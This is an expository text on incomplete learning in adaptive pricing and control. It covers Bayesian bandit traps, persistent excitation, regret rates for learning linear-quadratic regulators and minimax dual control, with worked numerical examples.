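*Incomplete learning* occurs when beliefs settle but the truth remains unidentified. In the examples so far, the agent ignored the value of information. Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that even a seller who takes this value fully into account, and so maximises expected discounted profit, may settle on the worse of two prices.

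Suppose an established treatment cures 65% of patients and the discount factor is 0.9. An untried drug has a Gittins index of 0.70, which is above 0.65, so the doctor tries it. If the first patient does not recover, the index falls to about 0.50 and the doctor returns permanently to the established treatment. The doctor would abandon a drug that cures 90% of patients at least one time in ten. The plan is still optimal, because most drugs that fail on the first patient are worse than this one, and looking for the exceptions would lose more cures, after discounting, than it would gain.

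Rothschild's seller had a finite list of prices, but learning can also stop when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. McLennan (1984) showed this in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, using two linear demand curves. For some pairs of curves, the optimal price converges with positive probability to the uninformative price, where the curves cross. Easley and Kiefer treated the question more generally and found that complete learning is optimal in some problems and not in others.

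Comparing the cost of a test with its later benefit shows which kind of stop has occurred. In the first pricing example at b = ½, a price that differs from 1 by h lowers expected revenue by h². It typically moves the belief by about 0.3h, which lets the seller choose better prices. For small h, this raises expected revenue in each later period by about 0.032h², so the test pays for itself only if there are more than about 31 later periods.

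With a discount factor of 0.9, all later periods together count as much as nine present ones, so the seller is right to stay at a price of 1 even though its belief is no better than a coin toss. If there are instead 1,000 periods that all count equally, staying at 1 is a defect of the myopic rule. The seller could charge 1.5 for the first 50 periods at an expected cost of 12.5. The data would then favour the wrong curve only about 2% of the time, and knowing the right one is worth 133 on average over the remaining 950 periods.

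Until recently, incomplete learning under optimal plans could be seen as a feature of special examples. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, dated December 1, 2026, show that in a standard model it is the normal outcome. The agent observes

y = a + θu + e

and knows neither the intercept a nor the slope θ. The prior is normal, the model is correct, and the actions lie in a bounded range. In their examples from advertising, pricing and monetary policy, every optimal plan leads to a wrong slope with probability one, for every discount factor below one. The agent can work this out before starting.

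This happens because only variation in u distinguishes the slope from the intercept. Each action increases the slope's precision by roughly the square of its distance from the average of past actions. Once the belief is fairly concentrated, additional tests are worth very little, so the optimal action is almost a smooth function of the belief. Each revision of the belief is proportional to the latest action's distance from the average, and the next action changes in proportion to the revision. The distances therefore shrink multiplicatively, and their squares have a finite sum. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) established this mechanism for myopic rules and rules of thumb. The second paper proves that optimal plans are close enough to such rules for the same argument to apply.

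A wrong estimate of the slope may reduce the payoff only slightly. In one simulated case, a firm chose its advertising u to maximise the expected value of y − u²/2. The true intercept and slope were both 1, so the best action was 1, with an expected payoff of 1.5. When the firm started from one concentrated prior, its median estimate of the slope after 1,000 periods was 0.53. Acting on that estimate would give an expected payoff of 1.39, about 7% below the best. The discount factor was only 0.6, so the firm had little reason to give up current payoff to learn more.

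The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about their long-run average payoff. For them, a policy that identifies the truth and converges to the best action is optimal, because the average payoff lost to testing can fall to zero. Kaji and colleagues also note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the result.

### Models that behave alike under feedback

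Adaptive controllers face a related problem when feedback ties their actions to the state. Suppose the true system is

y′ = y + u + e

where e has variance 1 and the cost at each step is y² + u². With the parameters known, the best rule is u = −0.62y, at an average cost of 1.62. Now suppose the controller has a second candidate model:

y′ = 0.77y + 0.5u + e

If this were true, the best rule would be u = −0.46y. A controller that adopts the second model and applies its rule expects

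y′ = (0.77 − 0.23)y + e = 0.54y + e

The true system under the same rule gives y′ = (1 − 0.46)y + e, which is also 0.54y + e. The two models now assign the same probability to every observation, so their relative likelihood stops changing. If early noise made the wrong model appear more likely, the controller will keep using it, at an average cost of 1.71.

In this example, data from the closed loop (the system together with its feedback rule) are not enough to identify the parameters. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied a general case with finitely many candidate models, each with its own control rule. At every step, the controller applies the rule for the model that makes the data so far most likely. They prove that the estimate converges to a model that correctly predicts how the system behaves under that model's own rule.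 The model may be wrong about how the system would behave under every other rule, including the best one.

Such an error is sometimes harmless. If the controller only has to bring the next y to zero, with no penalty on u, the best rule is u = −(a/θ)y, where a is now the coefficient of y and θ that of u. When the controller applies this rule with its estimates of a and θ, the predicted average of the next y is zero. If that prediction is correct, the rule is already the best one, even if both estimates are wrong. Den Boer and Zwart make a similar comparison to explain why pricing is harder. When a seller's wrong estimates correctly predict demand at the current price, that price is generally not the best.

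### Persistent excitation

*Persistent excitation* is a condition on the actions that excludes these failures. Let φ be the list of known quantities that multiply the unknown parameters. For pricing, φ is (1, p), because the parameters are an intercept and a slope. For the feedback example, it is (y, u). The condition is that there are a window length N and a positive number ρ such that, in every window of N steps,

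sum of (v·φ)² ≥ ρ

for every vector v of length one. Each v represents one combination of the parameters, and (v·φ)² is the evidence that an observation provides about it. The largest ρ that works for a given window is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices φφᵀ.

At a constant price of 1, φ is always (1, 1), so the sum is zero in the direction (1, −1). The two demand curves differ in this direction, since the second has an intercept 1.2 lower and a slope 1.2 higher. Under the rule u = −0.46y, φ is y × (1, −0.46), so however much y moves, the sum is zero in the direction (0.46, 1), which is also the direction in which the two models differ.

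Learning can be slow even under persistent excitation. A seller who alternates between prices of 0.9 and 1.1 persistently excites both parameters, but with a noise variance of 1, each period adds only 0.01 to the precision of the slope estimate. Reducing the slope's standard error to 0.1 therefore takes 10,000 periods.

The condition is also stricter than necessary when the parameters are fixed, because it requires fresh evidence at a constant rate forever. Den Boer and Zwart use a weaker condition from Lai and Wei (1982), which sums φφᵀ from the beginning instead of over a window. Under some assumptions about the noise, least-squares estimates converge to the truth if the sum's smallest eigenvalue grows without limit and the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue becomes negligible compared with the smallest. Evidence can therefore arrive more and more slowly without preventing convergence.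 This weaker condition is not enough for drifting parameters, because old evidence loses its relevance.

### Signs that learning has stopped

Stable estimates and accurate forecasts are not reassuring by themselves, because a stuck agent has both. More useful checks are:

- Track the smallest eigenvalue, or the variance of each important combination of parameters. Learning has stalled if the variance is still large and no longer falling.
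- Look at the actions. A nearly constant price, or a control signal that is an exact multiple of the state, leaves some combination of parameters untested.
- In a cautious controller, compare m² with P. If m² is much smaller and the action is shrinking while the output remains off target, the controller is probably turning off.
- Find a plausible rival model that recommends a different action, and calculate how far its predictions differ at the current action. At a price of 1.05, the two demand curves differ by 0.06, and it would take about 1,700 periods to reach odds of 20 to 1.

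The last check also indicates whether to intervene. A decisive test is worthwhile if the loss per period if the rival is true, multiplied by the rival's probability and the number of periods left, exceeds the loss from running the test.

### Remedies and their prices

The simplest way to prevent turn-off is to set a minimum size for the action. In the drifting example with q = 0.1, actions of at least 0.5 keep the variance from settling above about 0.68, whereas it grows without limit when the controller has turned off. At m = 0.2 and P = 0.68, using 0.5 instead of the cautious action adds only 0.04 to the expected loss per step. But the minimum applies even when the gain is well known and the system needs no correction. It also doesn't solve the feedback problem, because a large action proportional to y is as uninformative as a small one.

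In pricing, the corresponding rule is to forbid prices close to the uninformative one. Harrison and colleagues simulated this for their buy-or-not example, measuring the loss in periods of ideal profit:

| Forbidden distance | 10 customers | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

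With the widest band, the loss is slightly higher at first and much lower later. Without any band, the loss was 27 after 500 customers and still rising at a constant rate. Harrison and colleagues prove that the band limits the total loss to a constant, however many customers arrive. But the seller must know the uninformative price in advance, and with more than two possible curves the best price might lie inside the band.

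Scheduled tests require less knowledge. The seller charges fixed test prices at set times and otherwise uses the price that looks best. The tests keep producing evidence whatever the estimates are, but they continue even when ordinary prices already vary enough. Den Boer and Zwart add that the number of test prices must increase with the number of unknown parameters.

Testing only when learning has slowed loses less profit. In a second policy from Harrison and colleagues, the seller uses an experimental price only when the seller's belief is close to the one that causes the trap. With the best settings, the seller lost 4.1 periods of profit over 2,000 customers. The choice of experimental price matters, since using the uninformative price as the test led to losses of between 113 and 144.

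Adding random noise to the actions breaks the exact link between action and state. In the feedback example, suppose the controller has adopted the wrong model and adds noise of variance 0.01 to u. This raises the average cost by about 0.027 per step, and the odds in favour of the true model reach 20 to 1 after about 2,400 steps. Noise of variance 0.1 adds ten times as much cost per step but takes a tenth of the time, so the total added by the noise is about 65 either way. The stronger noise is preferable because it shortens the time spent using the wrong rule, which itself adds 0.09 to the cost at every step. Once the controller has the right model, further noise only raises the cost, so there is reason to let it decay. In a model of competing sellers, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) proves that the total cost of suitably decaying price experiments grows only as the square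 root of the number of periods.

A minimum on information changes the agent's actions only when they would otherwise vary too little. Den Boer and Zwart require the variance of all past prices to stay above a slowly falling limit. The seller uses the certainty-equivalent price unless it would break this limit, and otherwise chooses the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the past average. With one setting of the rule, the price must differ from the average by at least 0.07 after 100 periods and by 0.02 after 10,000. With this rule, the estimates converge to the true values, and regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of periods.

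In several pricing models, no policy can improve much on this rate. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) explains that the best price may be uninformative, so every test moves the seller away from it, and that some alternatives are always close enough to the truth to require many tests. With only two distinct demand curves, the seller has a single alternative to exclude, and a bounded loss is possible.

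Another remedy is to add an information term to the objective, as in explicit dual control, though this requires tuning its weight. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, points out that the term must depend on the controller's next action. A penalty on the present variance P would have no effect, because no action can change it.

Keskin and Zeevi propose a remedy without deliberate tests. Their controller estimates the parameter from a limited window of recent data and adapts the window's length. Estimates from less data vary more, and so do the actions based on them, which helps to keep the controller away from the uninformative point. The limited window also lets the controller follow a slowly changing parameter, but if the parameter is fixed, discarding old observations makes the estimate less precise.

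## Setting the amount of exploration in unknown linear systems

In the feedback example, adding noise to the actions let the controller correct a wrong model but also worsened its performance. For linear systems with unknown coefficients, theorists have worked out how quickly to reduce the noise and how much performance the agent must lose while it learns.

### Regret when the dynamics are unknown

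The *linear-quadratic regulator* is the linear-quadratic problem with a state that the agent sees exactly:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

The matrix A describes how the state moves by itself, and B describes how the inputs affect it. If the agent knows both, the best rule is a fixed linear one, u = −Kx. When it knows neither, its regret after T steps is its total cost minus T times the average cost of the best rule. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, credit this formulation to Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011).

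Take the system from the feedback example again, now written

x′ = ax + bu + w

where a and b are both 1 but the agent doesn't know this. The noise variance is 1 and each step costs x² + u². The best rule is u = −0.62x, at an average cost of 1.62. Apart from a bounded amount due to the end of the run,

regret = 2.62 × sum of the expected values of (u + 0.62x)²

The factor is the sum of 1 for the penalty on the input and 1.62 for the input's effect on later positions. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an exact version for any linear-quadratic regulator. All regret therefore comes from departures from the best rule, whether made by mistake or in order to learn.

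### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the agent uses certainty-equivalent control with added noise η, so that u = −kx + η, where k is the best coefficient for its current estimates. Then

x′ = (a − bk)x + bη + w

The disturbances keep moving x, so the agent learns the combination a − bk without deliberate exploration. The variance of that estimate falls as 1/t, and the resulting losses total only about 1.8 log T. But the agent needs η to separate a from b. The variance of its estimate of b is roughly one divided by the sum of the variances of η so far.

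Let the noise variance at step t be c/√t. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The noise costs 2.62c/√t per step. Since the sum of 1/√t up to T is about 2√T, the total is 5.24c√T.
2. After t steps, the noise variances add up to about 2c√t, so the squared error in b is about 1/(2c√t).
3. An error of δ in b, with the matching error in a that keeps a − 0.62b correct, shifts k by about 0.24δ and costs 0.17δ² per step. The cost is quadratic because the best k lies at the bottom of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero.
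4. The loss from estimation error is therefore about 0.085/(c√t) per step, or 0.17√T/c in total.

The sum, (5.24c + 0.17/c)√T, is smallest when c is about 0.18, where it equals 1.89√T. Over 10,000 steps this comes to 189, and the logarithmic part adds about 17. An agent that knew a and b would incur a loss of about 16,200 over the same run, so learning adds a little over 1%.

If the variance of the exploration noise falls like t^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, the noise adds about T^(1−p) to the total regret over T steps, and the estimation errors add about T^p. Both terms grow like √T when p = 1/2, and for any other p one of them grows faster.

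### How researchers settled the rate

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári used optimism, as in upper-confidence-bound rules for bandits. Among the models plausible given the data, their agent picks the one with the lowest achievable cost and follows the best rule for that model. They proved regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knew an efficient way to find the optimistic model.

In 2018, Dean and colleagues combined simple added noise with a controller designed to tolerate errors in the model. Their guarantee made the loss proportional to the estimation error rather than its square, so the best noise variance falls like t^(−1/3) and the regret grows like T^(2/3). Mania and colleagues proved that the loss under certainty-equivalent control is quadratic in the estimation error once the estimates are accurate enough, which reduces the regret's growth to √T. They credit Faradonbeh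 and colleagues with first noticing that this simple method achieves that rate. However, certainty equivalence needs more accurate estimates before it is sure to stabilise the system, so the error-tolerant controller is safer when errors are moderate.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, disproved a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible here. Some researchers had expected it because quadratic losses allow logarithmic regret in many simpler learning problems.

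The example illustrates their argument. All models with a = 1 + 0.62δ and b = 1 + δ behave identically under the rule u = −0.62x, though each has a different best rule. To find δ, the agent has to deviate from that rule. Let D be the sum of its squared deviations. The deviations add 2.62D to the agent's regret. They also leave a squared error in δ of at least about 1/D, which adds 0.17T/D over the run even if the agent makes all its deviations at the start. For any D, the two sum to at least 1.34√T. An agent that deviates less has lower regret if δ is zero, but higher regret in a nearby system.

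Simchowitz and Foster found that, for a system with n state variables and d inputs, regret of order √(d²nT) over T steps is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. Certainty-equivalent control with added noise achieves this rate if the agent re-estimates the model at intervals that double in length. More sophisticated exploration therefore can't improve how regret grows with T, d or n.

Random exploration works unusually well in linear systems because the response to a small input also reveals the response to a large one, so the agent never has to reach a particular state to learn. In problems with a finite set of states, random exploration can take exponentially long because the agent may need a particular series of actions to reach an informative state.

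### When ordinary control teaches enough

If the agent knows b in the example, it needs no added noise. It learns a − bk from normal operation and can then work out a, because it knows b and k. Only the logarithmic part of the regret remains, about 17 over 10,000 steps instead of 206. As Liu recounts, Jedra and Proutiere proved logarithmic regret for known B, given a controller that stabilises the system. For known A, they also had to assume that the optimal rule uses every combination of inputs.

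*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) gives an example of how learning can fail without deliberate exploration. A system has two inputs, and the agent initially believes that the second has no effect. Its certainty-equivalent rule never uses that input, so the agent never corrects this belief. Szpruch and colleagues run the system in repeated episodes and reserve some of them for exploration. The regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes, or like the squared logarithm of that number if ordinary control is informative enough.

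Liu gives a precise condition for systems that the agent sees exactly. Logarithmic regret is possible if every change to the model that is invisible under the optimal rule also leaves the optimal rule unchanged. The agent may then remain wrong about the system forever without harm. Liu illustrates this with a system of two state variables whose best rule is u = −0.3x₁. Consider two ways in which an unknown s might enter:

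x₁′ = (0.6 + 0.3s)x₁ + (1 + s)u + w₁

x₂′ = s(0.3x₁ + u) + w₂

When s appears in the upper equation, it cancels under the rule u = −0.3x₁, so it can't be estimated from data collected under that rule. But the best coefficient changes by about 0.15 per unit of s, and regret is of order √T. If s appears only in the lower equation, it still cancels under that rule, but its only effect is to penalise departures from the rule. The rule is therefore optimal for every s, and regret stays bounded. Adding another unknown that affects the best rule and can be observed in ordinary operation makes regret logarithmic.

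These rates apply when the agent has a nominal model and the true system is within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of it. At that distance, following the nominal rule without learning already gives regret of order √T. So when Liu's condition fails, learning can't improve the rate, though it may improve the constant. For larger neighbourhoods of fixed size, Liu proves logarithmic regret only under extra assumptions, such as an invertible A.

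### When the agent sees only noisy outputs

If the agent observes y = Cx + v instead of x, it has to learn a filter as well as a control rule. Unknown noise variances now matter, because they determine the Kalman gain. Mania and colleagues proved that the loss from certainty equivalence is still quadratic in the estimation error. Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order T^(2/3) or √T under various assumptions.

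Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, classifies the best worst-case rate over a given family of models, without assuming that the agent starts near the truth:

| Growth of regret | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Bounded | All models have the same optimal rule |
| Logarithmic | Information falls in proportion to g |
| T^(1−1/ρ), with ρ above 1 | Information falls like g^ρ |
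| Linear in T | Some models need different rules but produce identical data |

Here g is the squared difference between the optimal rules of two models. "Information" means what an agent can learn per step about which model is right, either from ordinary operation or from probes that add no more loss than using the wrong rule would. A rough calculation explains the exponent. The agent needs about 1/g^ρ steps to tell the two models apart, and until then it loses an amount proportional to g at each step. Over T steps, regret is largest for pairs the agent can only just tell apart. These have g near T^(−1/ρ), so regret grows like T times g, or T^(1−1/ρ). Setting ρ = 2 gives the square-root rate. Liu also constructs a family with ρ = 3/2, where regret grows like the cube root of T.

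In Liu's example of linear regret, the agent has a noisy reading y of one variable, z, but never sees another, h:

z′ = w₁

h′ = θz + u + w₂

The cost includes h², and the best rule is u = −θy/4. Since y never depends on θ or u, no experiment can reveal θ. An agent that does nothing loses θ²/4 at every step. This can't happen if the cost depends only on inputs and outputs, because the agent then observes every quantity in the cost. In that case, Liu proves that regret grows no faster than √T.

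Liu's policy doesn't need a controller known to stabilise every candidate model. Finding a suitable controller adds at most a logarithmic loss. If the coefficients of the family are exact decimals or fractions, a finite calculation can determine the rate before the agent collects any data.

### Why planning can still help

Simple noise is optimal only in its rate, which describes how regret grows over a long run. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which planned probing sometimes did far better than the alternatives. In the example, a noise variance of 1/√t gives the same rate as 0.18/√t but almost three times the regret. The best constant depends on a and b, which the agent doesn't know.

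Knowing the horizon also helps. The figure of 1.34√T was for an agent that made all its deviations at the start, while steadily fading noise gave 1.89√T. An agent that knows it has 10,000 steps could therefore reduce the total by almost 30% by concentrating its exploration early. *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019) reports a similar effect when a phase of random inputs comes before a phase of control. There is a best time to switch, after which further exploration worsens performance more than it improves it.

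The proofs are little help for short runs. Simchowitz and Foster bound the loss from an estimation error by 142P⁸ times the square of the error, where P is the cost-to-go coefficient, 1.62 in the example. This makes the multiplier about 6,700, while its true value is 0.17. The bound also requires errors below 1/(54P⁵), or 0.0017. With the best noise schedule, the standard error of b would take about a trillion steps to get that small. The controller will work well long before then, but this bound can't be used to show it.

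Early losses can matter most. If the agent gets the sign of b wrong, its feedback pushes the state away from zero and the loss grows exponentially. Simchowitz and Foster avoid this by using a controller known to stabilise the system until the estimates are reliable. The loss from this stage doesn't affect the √T term, but it could easily exceed that term in a run of a few hundred steps. Norman's experiments, in which planned probing sometimes saved so much, lasted only ten periods.

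Few studies compare exploration strategies directly. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) simulated one system for 100 steps under three controllers. The first did not explore, the second added untargeted noise, and the third explored to reduce the uncertainty that mattered most for later control. Untargeted noise led to slightly better control afterwards than targeted exploration did, but not by enough to offset the control cost of the noise, and the targeted controller had the lowest total cost.

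In *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) lower the penalties on combinations of state and input for which there is little data. If past data lie close to the line u = −0.62x, for example, departures from that line are penalized less. The modified problem is usually still a linear-quadratic regulator, so standard software can solve it, and the regret is again of order √T. Added noise, by contrast, keeps exciting directions that ordinary control already explores. In their simulations of two aircraft over 200 steps, the method used data more efficiently than the alternatives, including added noise. Both comparisons used only a few simulated systems, so they show that targeted exploration can help even when regret grows at the same rate, but not how much it usually helps.

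### Preparing for the worst case

The regret results treat disturbances as random. In *minimax dual control*, introduced earlier, an opponent chooses them along with the unknown coefficients, which then stay fixed. The controller tries to minimise, and the opponent to maximise, the expected total of

|x|² − γ²|w|²

where γ² is the price that the opponent pays for disturbances. If the controller can keep this total from growing without limit, then starting from zero, the expected sum of |x|² is never more than γ² times the sum of |w|². The smallest γ for which this is possible measures how well control can work in the worst case.

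The simplest example is

x′ = αx + bu + w

where the controller knows α but only knows that b is 1 or −1. If it also knew b, it could cancel αx exactly, leaving x′ = w, so γ would be 1. Rantzer's solution in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* shows that when the sign is unknown, the smallest possible value is

γ = α + √(1 + α²)

For α = 2, this is 4.24.

For each sign of b, the controller adds up the squared disturbances that would be needed to explain the data. Call these totals E₊ and E₋. If E₊ is much smaller, b is probably positive. The cost-to-go is the largest of three expressions:

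x² − γ²E₊

x² − γ²E₋

½(γ² + 1)x² − ½γ²(E₊ + E₋)

The last of these is the largest when the evidence is too weak to decide. The controller's action depends on the ratio

q = γ(E₋ − E₊) / (2αx²)

If q is at least 1, the controller acts as if b were certainly positive and uses u = −αx. If q is at most −1, it acts as if b were certainly negative and uses u = αx. If q is between −1 and 1, it uses u = −αx with probability (1 + q)/2 and u = αx otherwise.

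Suppose α is 2, x starts at 1, and b is positive, though the controller doesn't know this. With no data, q is zero, so the controller chooses between −2 and 2 with equal probability. Without disturbances, an action of −2 brings x to zero. An action of 2 takes x to 4, but it also provides information about the sign of b. E₊ is then 0 and E₋ is 16, so q is 1.06, which is just enough for certainty equivalence, and the next action brings x to zero. The total cost is 1 if the first action is −2 and 17 if it is 2, for an average of 9. The most harmful disturbance adds a further push of 0.24 after the wrong choice, which raises the average to 9.47 after subtracting the opponent's penalty for the disturbance. This matches the cost-to-go formula for x = 1 and no data.

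The coin toss protects the controller from the opponent. If the controller always pushed by −2 first, the opponent would make b negative and the cost would be at least 17 every time.

### Which systems the solution covers

The 2025 solution applies in any number of dimensions, but only under certain conditions. A must be a fixed multiple of a rotation or reflection but may otherwise be unknown, and B must be the identity matrix up to an unknown sign. The controller must observe the whole state, and the objective must not penalize inputs. In simulations with 10 and 100 dimensions, the controller brought the system to its moving target after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, when it had enough data to estimate every direction. The published proof of the general rule defers the details of two inequalities, though the one-dimensional rule above is easy to check by hand.

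*Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) allows a wider choice of A and of costs, including some that penalise inputs. It also points out that the minimax argument would fail without randomised actions, so exploration follows from the criterion and does not have to be added separately.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) covers systems with a known A and one input whose effect B is an unknown vector of limited length. This is closer to an ordinary engineering problem, but the solution satisfies only a Bellman inequality, so it guarantees an upper bound on the cost that may not be the lowest possible. In an unstable example with two state variables, the bound allows the sum of the squared states to reach 1,000 times the sum of the squared disturbances.

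The simulated controller did much better than that bound. It applied no input for the first three steps, while the state was near a direction that decays without control. It then randomised its input for one step, quickly learned B, and switched to certainty-equivalent control. The method has not yet been extended to an unknown A or to several inputs. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) deals with noisy outputs, but its controllers are approximate. Meijer and Rantzer review the wider subject in *Dual control: On exploration–exploitation in linear systems*, which is due to appear in an Annual Reviews journal in 2027.

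### Average cost or worst case

In *Dual Control*, Rantzer objects to the Bayesian approach because dynamic programming over beliefs takes too much computation and the resulting controllers can be sensitive to errors in the assumed structure of the system. The minimax controller uses a short formula instead of a grid of beliefs like the one Wang and colleagues needed. Its guarantee holds for any disturbance, including those that depend on the controller's actions.

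In exchange, it ignores useful knowledge. Suppose the engineer in the last example is 95% sure that b is positive. Pushing by −2 gives a loss of 1 if b is positive and 17 if it is negative, so the engineer expects an average loss of 1.8. The coin toss gives an average loss of 9 whichever sign is correct. The engineer would need a strong reason to accept the higher average loss just to guard against the unlikely sign. But if the 95% came from a poor model and b is usually negative in such machines, pushing by −2 would usually give a loss of 17.

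The worst-case bound is also a poor guide to long runs with ordinary noise. For α = 2, it allows the sum of squared positions to be as much as 18 times the sum of squared disturbances, but a controller that has learned the sign keeps the two sums nearly equal. Regret measures long-run performance much better, but it is not very informative about the first few steps, where the minimax guarantee already applies.
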